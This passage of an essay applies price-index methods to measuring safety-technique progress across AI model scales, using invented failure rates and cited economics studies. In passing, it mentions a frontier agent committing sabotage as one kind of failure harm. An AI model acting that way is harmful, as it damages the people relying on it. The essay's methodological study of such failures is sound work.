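| Equal gain | 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
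| Shrinking gain | 5% | 15% | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Growing gain | 15% | 5% | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Ranking reversal | 5% | 25% | 0.35 | 1.05 | 0.61 |

The Fisher index is nearly the same for a gain that is equal across model sizes as for one that grows with size, even though the growing gain removes a quarter of failures on small models and three quarters on frontier models.

### When an average describes nobody

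The statistician Arthur Bowley gave a sensible rule in 1901, which Diewert quotes. If the two indexes are close together, there is no difficulty. For example, indexes of 0.48 and 0.52 both mean that failures roughly halved, so their average of 0.50 is a fair summary. If the indexes differ by much, they are better treated as lower and upper limits, with their average only a first approximation.

In the reversal, the limits are 0.35 and 1.05. The Fisher figure of 0.61 is far from the ratio for both small models (0.25) and frontier models (1.25). It would be correct for a mix with about 36% frontier use, but neither year had that mix.

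Averages suit households better than they suit users of AI models. A family buys food, housing and transport together, so its cost of living is an average over many goods. Someone who runs only one small model on a laptop is not affected by changes at frontier scale. A company that sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a frontier model is more like the family, and could calculate an index from its own mix of models.

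### The gap as a warning

The distance between the two indexes is informative in itself. Hill (1999), in *International Comparisons Using Spanning Trees*, uses it to measure how far a comparison depends on the choice of formula:

spread = |ln(Laspeyres / Paasche)|

Hill compared price levels across 24 mostly rich countries in 1990. Of the comparisons involving the United States or Turkey, the one between those two countries had the largest ratio between the two indexes, 1.317, which is a spread of 0.28. In the running example, the ratio is 3 and the spread is 1.10.

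Anyone who publishes an average for safety techniques could therefore publish the spread beside it, to warn that the gain depends on scale. If one index is below 1 and the other is above 1, then, apart from noise, the ranking must reverse somewhere across the scales, because each index is a weighted average of the ratios at the separate scales and can't lie outside their range.

A small spread is less informative. When the old technique fails equally often at both scales, as it does here, the difference between the indexes is

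current-weighted − base-weighted = (change in frontier share) × (frontier ratio − small-model ratio)

which is 0.7 × (1.25 − 0.25) = 0.7. The difference vanishes if either factor is zero. Had use stayed at 90% and 10%, both indexes would have been 0.35 and the spread zero, with the ranking reversed all the same. Hill gives the matching conditions for prices: the spread is zero if all prices change in proportion, and also if all quantities do. It is safer to report the ratio at each scale too, here 0.25 and 1.25, which needs no data on use.

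A large spread between the two indexes can also be due to chance. Epidemiologists apply the same two formulas to death rates, with age groups in place of goods. Takahashi, Okada and colleagues (2007) compared deaths from biliary tract cancer in the towns and villages of one Japanese prefecture with the prefecture as a whole in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition of Comparability for Using Standardized Mortality Ratio*. The two indexes agreed closely in most places. But for men in the village of Satomi, the death rate was 2.47 times the prefecture's when weighted by the prefecture's age groups, and 1.59 times when weighted by the village's own. Satomi had only about four such deaths in six years, too few to rule out chance. A spread between safety indexes likewise needs an error bar, especially if one scale has few test cases or training runs.

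### Users, actions or harm

So far "use" has been a single quantity, but it could mean several things. The economist Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1888 that "there are as many kinds of average as there are purposes", and the same is true of weights.

Suppose 90 people each send 10 requests a day to a small model, while 10 people each run agents on a frontier model that take a total of 360 actions a day. Frontier models then account for 10% of the users but 80% of the actions. The index is 0.35 when weighted by users and 1.05 when weighted by actions. This is the same disagreement as before, but within a single year.

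Price statisticians know this problem as the choice between "democratic" and "plutocratic" indexes. A democratic index counts every household equally, whereas a plutocratic one counts every dollar equally, so households that spend more have more influence. When cigarette prices rise, the democratic index rises more than the plutocratic one, because cigarettes take up a larger share of poorer households' budgets. The National Research Council found that statistical offices always publish plutocratic indexes. It preferred democratic indexes for many purposes, above all compensation, but thought them hard to produce.

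For AI models, counting users is suited to measuring how much safer a typical person's model has become, and counting actions is suited to measuring how many failures occur.

Data on actions are easier to find. OpenRouter, which passes requests to hundreds of models, publishes how many tokens each model handles. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reconstructs weekly token and request counts from November 2023 to October 2026. Half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies by purpose are for programming, so weighting by tokens would give coding a lot of influence.

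These figures also show why old baskets are risky for AI. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that Chinese open models' share of weekly tokens rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. A basket as old as the American one of 1999 would not have included them.

Converting such data into weights by scale takes some guesswork. Proprietary models from outside China handled about 70% of the tokens, and developers often keep the sizes of such models secret. OpenRouter also can't count people who use a developer's own app.

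A third option is to weight each scale by expected harm, which is its share of use multiplied by the harm a typical failure does there. A failure by a more capable model may do more damage, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much more. The table shows the running example with three invented values.

| Harm of a frontier failure, relative to a small-model failure | Base-weighted | Current-weighted | Fisher |
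|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.35 | 1.05 | 0.61 |
| 10 times | 0.78 | 1.23 | 0.98 |
| 100 times | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.21 |

The failure rates are the same in every row. With equal harm, the Fisher index shows a large improvement. At 10 times the harm it shows almost no change, and at 100 times all three indexes show a worsening.

The spread shrinks down the table because frontier models come to dominate both baskets, so both indexes approach the frontier ratio of 1.25. At 100 times the harm, the indexes differ by only 7%. The ranking still reverses between scales, but small models now carry too little weight for the reversal to affect the spread much.

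### Where the comparison with prices fails

The family in the earlier example bought less butter because it became more expensive. Such switching is why the Laspeyres index usually exceeds the Paasche index, though the National Research Council warns that this is not a law, even for prices. In the running example, use moved instead towards the scale where the new technique fails more often, and the current-weighted index is three times the base-weighted one.

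Use of AI models seems to respond little even to price. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7% more, though this correlation doesn't show what effect a price cut would have. Use probably responds even less to failure rates, since users can look up a price but seldom know how often a model misbehaves.

This objection means that the indexes can't be interpreted in the usual economic way, as approximations to the cost of keeping the same standard of living. But their arithmetic doesn't depend on anyone's choices. Epidemiologists find the same formulas useful for comparing death rates, even though people don't choose their age group. A base-weighted index of 0.35 still means that the first year's mix of use would have had 65% fewer failures with the new technique, and Fisher's average is still better than the ordinary one by the time reversal test.

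A second difficulty is that harm has no market price. Statisticians can add bread to rent because both are priced in the same currency, but there is no common unit for a rude answer from a small model and an act of sabotage by a frontier agent. Even rates of the same kind of failure may not be comparable across scales, because tests measure how often models fail on chosen cases, many of them hostile, rather than in ordinary use. If tests exaggerate failures by the same factor at every scale, the factor cancels out of the index. If the factor varies with scale, it changes the weights, just as a difference in harm does.

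Developers can still make conditional statements without knowing the exchange rate. In the running example, the base-weighted index reaches 1 when a frontier failure does 27 times as much harm as a small-model failure. Anyone confident that the true ratio is below 27 can conclude that the new technique would have reduced harm under the first year's mix. With the second year's mix, the threshold is 0.75, so the new technique increases harm even if failures are equally harmful at both scales. Publishing these thresholds would let readers apply their own judgement of harm.

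The most serious objection is that thousands of avoided rude answers don't make up for a catastrophe, whereas a family that overspends on fuel can save on food. Rare catastrophes can also dominate expected harm without affecting the measured failure rate. Suppose a technique cuts minor failures from 20% to 5% of uses but raises catastrophic ones from one to two in a million, and a catastrophe does a million times as much harm as a minor failure. The failure rate falls by three quarters, but expected harm per use rises from 1.2 to 2.05, counting the harm of a minor failure as 1. A test with 1,000 cases would have about a 0.2% chance of including even one catastrophe at the new rate.

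A price index also ignores the total amount bought. Two of the 21 properties in Diewert and Shimizu's list require that multiplying all of one period's quantities by the same number leave the index unchanged. This is reasonable for prices, since buying twice as much of everything isn't inflation. For catastrophes, the total matters a lot. If each use has a two in a million chance of causing a catastrophe and failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18% over 100,000 uses and 86% over a million.

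An index of failure rates therefore works only for failures common enough to measure and mild enough to add together. For catastrophic failures, developers would need to estimate the rate separately at each scale and multiply it by total use at that scale, so that a low rate on small models can't offset a high one on frontier models.

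## When one number can describe progress at every scale

In the running example, changing the weights turned a 65% fall in failures into a 5% rise. The weights matter only because the new technique's effect differs between scales. If it cut failures by the same factor at every scale, every weighted average would equal that factor. Economists have worked out exactly when the cost of living has this property, and a similar condition applies to failure rates. They have also found ways to measure growth when the condition fails, which show what data a measure of safety progress would need.

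### The cost of a standard of living

The base-weighted and current-weighted indexes price a fixed list of goods. In 1924 the Russian economist Konüs proposed pricing a fixed standard of living instead, so that households can switch to cheaper goods as long as they end up no worse off. Let C(u, p) be the least that a household must spend to reach standard of living u at prices p. Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, defines the index for a change in prices from p0 to p1 as

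Konüs index = C(u, p1) / C(u, p0)

The result can depend on the chosen standard. *How to Measure Living Standards and Productivity* (Oulton, 2009) gives the example of a poor household that spends 60% of its budget on food, as working-class families did in the 1850s. If food prices rise 20% and other prices stay the same, this household needs close to 12% more money to live as well as before, because it can hardly replace food with clothing or housing. A modern British household that spends 15% of its budget on food needs at most 3% more.

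### When the standard doesn't matter

Preferences are homothetic if rich and poor households facing the same prices buy goods in the same proportions, so a household with twice the budget buys twice as much of everything. The Konüs index is the same for every standard of living if and only if preferences are homothetic. Samuelson and Swamy (1974), in *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality*, called this the homogeneity theorem, and Pollak (1975), in *The Intertemporal Cost of Living Index*, described it as well known.

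To prove the "if" part, suppose that preferences are homothetic. Standards of living have no natural unit, so we can number them in such a way that doubling every purchase doubles u. Let c(p) be the least cost of reaching standard 1. Buying u times the cheapest basket for standard 1 reaches standard u and costs u·c(p). No cheaper basket can reach u, because dividing it by u would give a basket that reaches standard 1 for less than c(p). Therefore

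C(u, p) = u·c(p)

and the Konüs index is u·c(p1) / (u·c(p0)) = c(p1)/c(p0). The standard of living cancels out.

For the "only if" part, suppose the index between any two sets of prices is the same for every standard. Let p0 be the reference prices and let I(p) be the index from p0 to p. Then C(u, p) = C(u, p0)·I(p). We can renumber each standard by its cost at the reference prices, so that C(u, p0) = u. This gives C(u, p) = u·I(p), which is the same form as before with c(p) = I(p).

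The last step is to show that rich and poor households buy goods in the same proportions. If the price of bread rises by a tiny amount, the cost of keeping the same standard of living rises by that amount times the number of loaves the household buys. Switching to other goods saves almost nothing, because the household was already buying the cheapest basket. So, assuming C changes smoothly, the quantity of each good is the rate at which C rises with that good's price. Since C = u·c(p), this rate is u times the corresponding rate for c. Every quantity contains the same factor u, so the ratio of bread to butter is the same at every standard of living.

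Real preferences are not homothetic. In 1857 Engel observed that households spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they get richer, and Oulton cites a later study that found the same pattern in some 40 surveys from about 30 countries. Inflation therefore generally differs between rich and poor. It can still be the same for particular price changes, such as every price doubling, because the theorem is about all possible price changes.

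### The factoring condition for failure rates

For safety techniques, scale can replace the standard of living in the theorem, the technique can replace prices, and the failure rate can replace cost. This substitution is an inference from the mathematics, since no published work appears to have applied the theorem to safety techniques.

Let F(s, t) be the failure rate at scale s with technique t. The ratio between any two techniques' failure rates is the same at every scale if and only if

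F(s, t) = g(s)·h(t)

where g depends only on scale and h only on the technique. If this holds, g(s) cancels from the ratio and leaves h(new)/h(old). Conversely, suppose that the ratio between any two techniques is the same at every scale. Choose one technique as a reference, let g(s) be its failure rate, and let h(t) be the constant ratio of technique t's failure rate to the reference's. Their product is F(s, t).

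The condition can hold whether larger models are safer or more dangerous than small ones. Suppose that untreated small models fail 40% of the time and untreated frontier models 20%. An old technique that halves failures lowers these rates to 20% for small models and 10% for frontier models, and a new one that cuts failures to a quarter lowers them to 10% and 5%. At both scales, the new technique therefore leaves half as many failures as the old one. Each technique also closes the same share of the headroom at both scales, 50% for the old one and 75% for the new one.

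For the power-law curves a·C^(−b), where C is now compute, the condition holds only if all the techniques have the same exponent b. Even then, it can fail if the failure rate has a floor. Suppose that no technique removes the last 2 percentage points of failures and that the new technique halves the rest. The new technique then reduces a failure rate of 42% to 22%, about half the old rate, but reduces a rate of 6% only to 4%, two thirds of the old rate.

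A single number can describe progress at every scale on one measure but not on another. Suppose the old technique's failure rate falls from 40% to 30%, 20% and 10% with each tenfold increase in compute, and the new technique always does as well as the old one would with ten times the compute. The compute-equivalent gain is 10 at every scale, but the ratio of the new failure rate to the old one falls from three quarters at the smallest scale (30% against 40%) to half at a hundred times that compute (10% against 20%). If both failure rates follow power laws in compute with the same exponent and no floor, each measure gives a single number.

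Checking the condition for two techniques takes tests at two or more scales. For two scales, one computes

[F(small, new) × F(frontier, old)] / [F(small, old) × F(frontier, new)]

which equals 1 if the condition holds. In the running example it is (5 × 20)/(20 × 25) = 0.2. Noise makes the check rather insensitive. Suppose the true failure rates are 20% with the old technique and 10% with the new one at both scales, and that each measurement uses 1,000 separate test cases. Even ignoring differences between training runs, the ratios at the two scales would have to differ by about 37% to be significant.

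Some published results miss the condition by enough for a rough check to show it. Kumar and colleagues' figures for staged and standard DPO imply that the staged version's failure rate was at least 56% of the standard version's on the smallest model and at most 22% on the largest. The two methods therefore do not factor, although each size had only one training run. The closest known case of factoring comes from Howe and colleagues, who found that adversarial training helped small and large classifiers about proportionally when the attack stayed the same.

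In Oulton's equations, firms are a closer economic parallel than households, because a firm's output can be measured directly, like a model's size. The logarithm of a firm's costs changes each year by an amount that depends on input prices but not on output, so technical progress cuts costs by the same factor for small and large firms facing the same prices. A similar equation for safety would need an extra term for the interaction between progress and scale, and that term would be zero only if the factoring condition held.

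### A reversal changes the sign

When a gain merely shrinks or grows with scale, a range can describe it accurately, though no single figure can. In the earlier example of a shrinking gain, failures fell by between 25% and 75%.

In a reversal, such as the running example with its ratios of 0.25 and 1.25, the choice of reference scale determines whether the new technique counts as progress. The check described above can't detect a reversal by itself, because ratios of 0.1 and 0.5 would also give 0.2, even though the new technique would then be much better at both scales. Detecting a reversal therefore requires looking at the separate ratios too.

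Whether the cost of living rises or falls can likewise depend on the household. Suppose food prices rise by 20% while all other prices fall by 10%, and neither of Oulton's households changes what it buys. The cost of living then rises by 8% for the household that spends 60% on food (0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.08) and falls by 5.5% for the one that spends 15%.

Unlike a household, which can't keep paying last year's prices, a developer can keep using an old technique. A new invention can therefore lower the best-available curve (the lowest failure rate that any known technique achieves at each scale) but never raise it. In the running example, the ratios for this curve are 0.25 and 1, so one shows large progress and the other shows none.

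### Measuring growth when rich and poor face different inflation

A common way to measure growth in living standards is to subtract each year's inflation from the growth in spending and add up the results. If preferences are not homothetic, this mixes different standards of living, because households' purchases change as they grow richer over the period. *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences* (Jaravel and Lashkari, 2023) corrects for this by defining a household's real consumption as the least it would have to spend, at the prices of a chosen base year, to live as well as it does now.

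Their basic algorithm works forward from the base year:

1. Set each household's real consumption in the base year equal to its spending.
2. Calculate each household's inflation over the next year by weighting price changes by its own spending shares.
3. Fit a curve across households that shows how this inflation varies with real consumption.
4. Add up the slopes of these curves since the base year. The total, Λ, is the percentage by which the price index since the base year is higher for a household with 1% more real consumption.
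5. Update each household's real consumption using

growth in real consumption = (growth in spending − own inflation) / (1 + Λ)

6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the following year.

The same procedure can run backwards from the base year. Growth rates here are changes in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes when small.

Suppose luxuries have become relatively cheap since the base year, so that Λ is −0.05, and a household's spending rises by 5% while the prices it pays rise by 3%. The uncorrected gain is 2%. The corrected gain is 2/0.95, or about 2.1%, because moving up to a higher standard of living costs relatively less than it did in the base year. If the base year is in the future instead, the same trend makes Λ positive, and with Λ = 0.05 the gain is 2/1.05, or about 1.9%.

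The method assumes that all households have the same preferences and face the same prices, so a richer household's spending shows how a poorer one would spend if its income rose. Jaravel and Lashkari tested the method on a thousand simulated households whose preferences they knew, and the corrected figures were almost indistinguishable from the true ones.

They then applied the method to American data on 598 kinds of purchases, broken down by income percentile. Between 1955 and 2019, prices rose by about 700% for the highest-income households and 875% for the lowest-income ones. The table shows how the correction changes average growth in real consumption per household.

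| Method | Total growth, 1955–2019 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 270% | 2.07% |
| Corrected, 1984 prices | 267% | 2.05% |
| Corrected, 2019 prices | 232% | 1.89% |

At 2019 prices, the correction lowers growth by 0.18 percentage points a year, more than the 0.11-point gap between the Laspeyres and Paasche growth rates for the same period. The data before 1984 are less reliable because detailed household surveys exist only for 1960 and 1972, and Jaravel and Lashkari had to fill in the missing years.

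The direction of the error depends on the base year. For the better-documented period from 1984 to 2019, the uncorrected method understates real consumption in 2019 by about 1.5% at 1984 prices, so it understates growth. At 2019 prices, it understates real consumption in 1984 by about 3.2%, so it overstates growth. The correction at 1984 prices in the table is small because the uncorrected method understates real consumption in both 1955 and 2019 by about 2%, and the two errors happen to cancel.

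Measured progress in AI capabilities also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues found gains that grew by 63% a year against one baseline and did not grow against another.

The American correction is modest partly because inflation didn't differ much between households. The 2019 price index was only about 1.2 times as high for the poorest households as for the richest. In the running example, the ratio of new to old failures is five times as high on frontier models as on small ones, so a progress figure would depend far more on its reference scale.

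### Other methods and what they assume

Economists have proposed several other ways to hold the standard of living fixed. They differ mainly in what they need to know about buyers.

Oulton weights price changes by "compensated" shares, the shares of its budget that a household would spend on each good at current prices if its standard of living had stayed at the base-year level. His method calculates these shares from how demand for each product responds to income, which takes two numbers per product. It doesn't require estimating how demand for each product responds to every price, which would take more than three centuries of annual data for the roughly 650 items in the British index. The method starts with an ordinary price index, uses it to estimate real incomes, adjusts the spending shares, recalculates the index and repeats until the result settles. It assumes that everyone has the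 same tastes and that a particular family of equations describes demand.

Baqaee and Burstein (2021), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, allow tastes to change. They value the past by the tastes and standard of living of the final year, and work backwards from that year's spending shares. This holds tastes and living standards fixed, so the shares change only when buyers respond to relative prices. The method therefore needs good estimates of how readily buyers switch between goods, but not of how they respond to income.

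The choice can matter a lot. By the usual measure, American productivity grew by 60% between 1947 and 2014. Over that period, spending shifted towards industries with slow productivity growth. If rising incomes and changing tastes caused that entire shift, Baqaee and Burstein's measure gives growth of only 47%.

Baqaee, Burstein and Koike-Mori (2024), in *Measuring Welfare by Matching Households Across Time*, instead match households in different years that were equally well off. The earlier household's spending shows what the later one would have bought at the earlier year's prices. They applied this method to British surveys from 1974 to 2017 but could not produce a figure for roughly the richest 2% of households in 2017, because no household in the earlier surveys was as well off.

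Baqaee and colleagues criticise Jaravel and Lashkari's algorithm, which produces figures for all households, because of the same problem. In artificial examples where the range of living standards shifted over time, they found that the algorithm could make large errors or fail to converge, and that more data did not help. This is a serious concern for AI, because frontier scale rises almost every year and the largest models have no earlier counterpart.

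### What safety researchers would have to test

Safety researchers can skip most of the algebra. Economists need it because they have to infer a household's standard of living from its spending, whereas a developer knows how large a model is. But researchers would still need a cross-section, meaning results for several scales in each year. An invented example shows why. Medium-sized models are at the frontier in the first year and large ones in the second, and each number is the new technique's failure rate divided by its predecessor's.

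| | Medium models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| First year's new technique | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Second year's new technique | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both years together | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Over the two years, failures fell by 55% on medium models and 60% on large ones. Someone who tests only at each year's frontier sees failures halve twice and concludes that they fell by 75%. That figure combines the first year's gain on medium models with the second year's gain on large models, so it doesn't describe progress at any scale. With different numbers, the same method could understate progress.

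Researchers would therefore have to run each year's leading technique and its predecessor through the same tests at several scales that year. Testing two techniques at three scales, with three training runs for each combination, would take 18 runs, not counting any for tuning. This would give a progress figure for each scale, and anyone could choose a reference scale later without repeating the tests.

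No large models existed in the first year, so the large-model result for that year couldn't be measured at the time. A developer can measure it later by applying the old technique and its predecessor to a new model, provided that both still work on it. Economists can't do the equivalent, because they can't go back to 1974 and survey a richer household.

Filling the gap by extrapolation would be much less reliable. Suppose researchers measure the ratio between two techniques at three scales, each ten times the last, with the same failure rates and 1,000 test cases per measurement as before. If they fit a straight line to the logarithms of the ratios and extend it to a scale a hundred times larger, the 95% margin of error is a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. That margin includes only the error from the choice of test cases, and it assumes the trend is a straight line. By comparison,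 Jaravel and Lashkari fitted each year's curve to a hundred income groups.

### When scale changes its meaning

The economists' methods assume that households with the same standard of living would spend their money the same way at the same prices. Models of the same size vary more than that, as the uneven gains from Kumar and colleagues' staged training showed, so a progress figure "at 8 billion parameters" also depends on the model family.

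Jaravel and Lashkari extend their method to characteristics such as age and find that the ageing of the American population matters much less than rising incomes. In Kumar and colleagues' results, by contrast, the differences between model families were more than half as large as the change with model size, so researchers would have to test several families at each scale or report progress for each family separately.

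New architectures raise a harder problem because they can change what "scale" means. A mixture-of-experts model might have 100 billion parameters but use only 10 billion of them for each piece of text. Suppose a new technique cuts failures by 50% on ordinary models with 10 billion parameters but by only 20% on those with 100 billion. The expected reduction on the mixture-of-experts model is then 50% if one counts only the parameters it uses for each piece of text, or 20% if one counts all of them, and the true reduction may be neither. Training compute is also an incomplete measure of scale because it excludes the compute a model uses to answer.

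Baqaee and Burstein handle changing tastes by judging past prices by today's tastes. As a partial remedy, researchers could similarly run both years' techniques on today's models. This would compare the techniques on the same architecture, which is the comparison that matters most to a developer choosing a technique now. But next year's comparison would use next year's models, so the two results would not refer to the same scale in any useful sense, even if both were labeled "100 billion parameters".

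## Linking one year to the next when techniques and models drop out

Running techniques from two different years on the same models gives a clean comparison, but few models stay available for long. Price statisticians have the same problem with products. *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem* (Diewert, 2021) quotes an official manual as saying that in many economies, 2 or 3% of the prices in a sample disappear each month as new products replace old ones. If that rate held, half the sample would be gone within two to three years.

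Fox, Levell and O’Connell (2025), in *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data*, measured product turnover in Britain. They used scanner data, in this case records of the barcoded groceries and household supplies that about 30,000 households bought each year from 2012 to 2019. In a typical product category, only 32% of spending in the last month went to items that anyone in the sample had bought in the first month.

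The usual solution, called chaining, is to compare each period only with the one before it and multiply the results. If failures fall by half in one year and by a fifth in the next, the chained index is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Each comparison needs only the items present in both periods. The economist Alfred Marshall recommended this in 1887 because he thought the problem of new goods was "insuperable" when comparing two distant dates without statistics for the years between.

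### How a chain drifts

Chaining can produce a trend where none exists. Suppose small and frontier models both have a failure rate of 10% in year 1. In year 2, developers adopt a technique that changes the failure rate to 5% for small models and 20% for frontier models. In year 3, they go back to the old technique, and both rates return to 10%. Small models account for half of all use in year 1, 80% in year 2 and half again in year 3.

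The base-weighted index uses the first year's shares for the first link and the second year's shares for the second:

year 1 to year 2: (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20) / 10 = 1.25

year 2 to year 3: 10 / (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20) = 1.25

The chained index is 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56. This apparent 56% rise in failures is an error called chain drift, because the failure rates and the shares of use are the same as they were at the start.

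The Fisher index avoids it here because the current-weighted index is 0.8 for each link, which makes each Fisher link √(1.25 × 0.8) = 1. But this depends on the shares of use returning to their earlier values at the same time as the failure rates. Suppose instead that the small-model share falls to 30% in year 3 and recovers to 50% only in year 4.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
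| Failure rate, small models | 10% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Failure rate, frontier models | 10% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Small models' share of use | 50% | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Chained base-weighted index | 1 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Chained Fisher index | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The chained Fisher index now ends at 0.90, which indicates a 10% improvement when there was none. The link from year 3 to year 4 can't correct this because the failure rates no longer change, so the link equals 1 regardless of the shares.

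Both formulas fail the circularity test, which requires the chain to agree with the direct comparison:

P(1,2) × P(2,3) = P(1,3)

Here P(1,2) is the index from year 1 to year 2, and so on. An index with one fixed set of weights q always passes, because the middle term cancels:

Σ(p2 × q)/Σ(p1 × q) × Σ(p3 × q)/Σ(p2 × q) = Σ(p3 × q)/Σ(p1 × q)

The price of passing is that the weights grow out of date.

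In shops, quantities return to normal later than prices because shoppers stock up during a sale and buy less than usual after it ends. Diewert describes a Dutch detergent whose sales rose about a thousandfold when its price was halved. In an artificial example with two products, one of which has a sale followed by a slump in purchases, Diewert finds that the chained base-weighted index ends at 1.87 and the chained Fisher index at 0.98, when both should be 1.

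Small errors of this kind add up when the links are monthly. Fox and colleagues calculated a chained Törnqvist index for British prices. This index takes a geometric average of price changes, weighting each product by its average share of spending in the two months being linked. It fell by 16% over the eight years, while a method free of chain drift gave a rise of 2.5%. In ten of the 178 product categories, the chained index fell by more than half. Quarterly links reduced the drift but did not remove it.

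Drift from shifting weights is probably milder for safety techniques, partly because a progress measure would be linked annually rather than monthly. This drift arises when shares of use respond to failure rates in other periods, which probably doesn't happen much with AI models.

### Drift from a ranking reversal

A chain of safety comparisons can drift even without weights if its links use different models. In the running example, suppose everyone starts with small models and switches to the new technique, which lowers failures from 20% to 5%, a link of 0.25. Everyone then moves to frontier models, where the old technique works better. Switching back lowers failures from 25% to 20%, a link of 0.8.

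The chained index is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, an improvement of 80%. Yet the technique and the failure rate are the same as at the start. Each link correctly measures the benefit of a switch, but neither includes the rise from 5% to 25% when users moved to larger models. A field that kept replacing its techniques as models grew could report progress every year without any lasting reduction in failures.

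This can't happen if the factoring condition, F(s, t) = g(s)·h(t), holds. Each link then equals h(new)/h(old) on any model, so the intermediate techniques cancel when the links are multiplied. Fox and colleagues give the economic equivalent, which is that under the usual formulas, chained and direct comparisons agree exactly only if preferences are homothetic.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* documents a related problem in rankings of AI models. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Its ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor i a positive strength π and sets

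probability that i beats j = π(i) / (π(i) + π(j))

This lets the site rank two models that were never compared directly, provided other comparisons connect them and the conditions stay the same. But users' questions change, and models drop out. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site had almost stopped sampling 205 models without announcing it, in addition to the 47 it publicly listed as retired.

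The study simulated four models on two kinds of task. The first 1,000 comparisons came mostly from one kind, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the other. Removing one model halfway through changed the ranking of the other three. The removed model's early results still counted, but it had no results on the later mix of tasks to balance them. The study chose model strengths that differed sharply between tasks, so it shows that such errors are possible but not how common they are.

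A complete break is worse, because if no comparison connects two groups of models, the data can't determine their relative strength at all. The same would be true of two groups of safety techniques that no one had tested on a common model.

### Comparing every pair of years

One remedy for chain drift is to compare every pair of periods, instead of only neighbouring ones. The GEKS method, named after Gini, Eltető, Köves and Szulc, does this with the Fisher index. For T years, the level in year t is

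level(t) = [F(1,t) × F(2,t) × … × F(T,t)]^(1/T)

where F(r,t) is the Fisher index from year r to year t. The change between any two years is the ratio of their levels. Circularity then holds automatically, since level(2)/level(1) × level(3)/level(2) = level(3)/level(1).

In the four-year table, every Fisher comparison equals 1 except the one between years 2 and 3, which is 0.90. GEKS spreads that discrepancy over all the years and gives levels of 1, 1.03, 0.97 and 1. The final year is correct, but year 3 is slightly too low. Its level should be 1 because its failure rates are the same as in year 1. *On the Theory and Practice of Proper Indexes* (Diewert, 2026) lists as a known weakness that GEKS can give different price levels to two periods with identical prices.

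Adding a year of data can also change the GEKS levels for earlier years. With only the first three years of data, the levels would have been 1, 1.04 and 0.96. Adding year 4 changes the levels for years 2 and 3, even though it provides no new information about the failure rates in those years. This is called the extension problem. It troubles statistical offices because they normally don't revise published inflation figures, which wages and benefits may depend on.

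Their usual compromise is to calculate GEKS over a rolling window of, say, the latest 25 months and join each new window to the published series, which brings back some drift. Fox and colleagues recommend a "mean splice", which makes the join at every month that the two windows share and averages the results. With this splice and the Törnqvist version of GEKS, the median drift was only about 0.01 percentage points a month, or 1.3 points over the eight years.

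Drift was larger in categories where products came and went quickly. Each extra percentage point of annual turnover was associated with about 0.17 points more drift over the whole period. Turnover and the other factors examined, such as seasonal prices and promotions, explained only 13% of the variation in drift between categories, so high turnover is a warning sign but not a reliable predictor.

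Safety researchers have less reason to avoid revisions, because no wages or pensions depend on their figures. They could recalculate the whole series each year and date each published version. If a regulation set a threshold using such an index, they would need a rule for joining windows as well.

### Linking the most similar years

A second remedy keeps the chain but links each period to the earlier period whose relative prices are most like its own, even if that is not the most recent one. Hill developed the idea for comparisons between countries.

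This linking method works perfectly in the four-year example. Years 3 and 4 have the same failure rates as year 1, so both link directly to year 1 and get an index of 1.

Linking similar months worked much less well on British shopping data. For the median product category, it narrowed the gap with the drift-free index only from 0.13 to 0.09 percentage points a month. Over the eight years, that compounds to an error of about 8%, compared with about 12% for ordinary chaining. Fox and colleagues found that the most similar month was often the previous one, so the two methods used many of the same links.

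In 2023 Diewert wrote that one version of similarity linking was "guaranteed" to be free of chain drift. In 2026 he withdrew this claim as too strong, citing their results. He explained that a basket may contain some products with frequent sales and others with smooth price changes. If the products with smooth price changes have most of the weight, the method links neighbouring months, and the products with frequent sales still cause drift.

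Smooth trends make ordinary chaining much safer. When Diewert applied similarity linking to 15 broad categories of American consumption from 2000 to 2025, the method linked each year to the one before, as ordinary chaining does. Consumption grew by 81% according to the chained Fisher index and by 84% according to GEKS.

Similarity linking would probably not improve annual comparisons of safety techniques much. Frontier scale rises almost every year, so the most similar year will usually be the previous one. Similarity may be more useful for choosing which models to link. Gains can differ between model families, so a new model from the same family may be a better link than one that matches only in parameter count.

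### Techniques and scales that did not exist before

Every method so far needs an item to be present in both periods of a comparison, so new items enter late. This matters when most improvement comes from new items. *The Price of Intelligence* compares two ways of tracking AI service prices. Following each model's own price from January 2025 to July 2026 gives a fall of 0.07 a year in the logarithm of price, or about 7%. Adjusting for the capability of the models on sale gives a fall of 0.51 a year, or about 40%, because buyers gained mostly from better new models rather than cheaper old ones.

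An index that compared each safety technique only with itself from one year to the next would show no progress at all, because the same technique on the same model and test leaves the same failure rate, apart from noise. The index has to keep the model the same between two years and let the technique change.

The economist John Hicks proposed in 1940 that statisticians treat a new product as if it had already existed, at a price just high enough that nobody bought it. The fall from this reservation price to the actual price measures what buyers gained. But nobody observes reservation prices. Diewert calls estimating them "an impossible mission" in one standard approach, and says that economists have no agreed way to treat new products.

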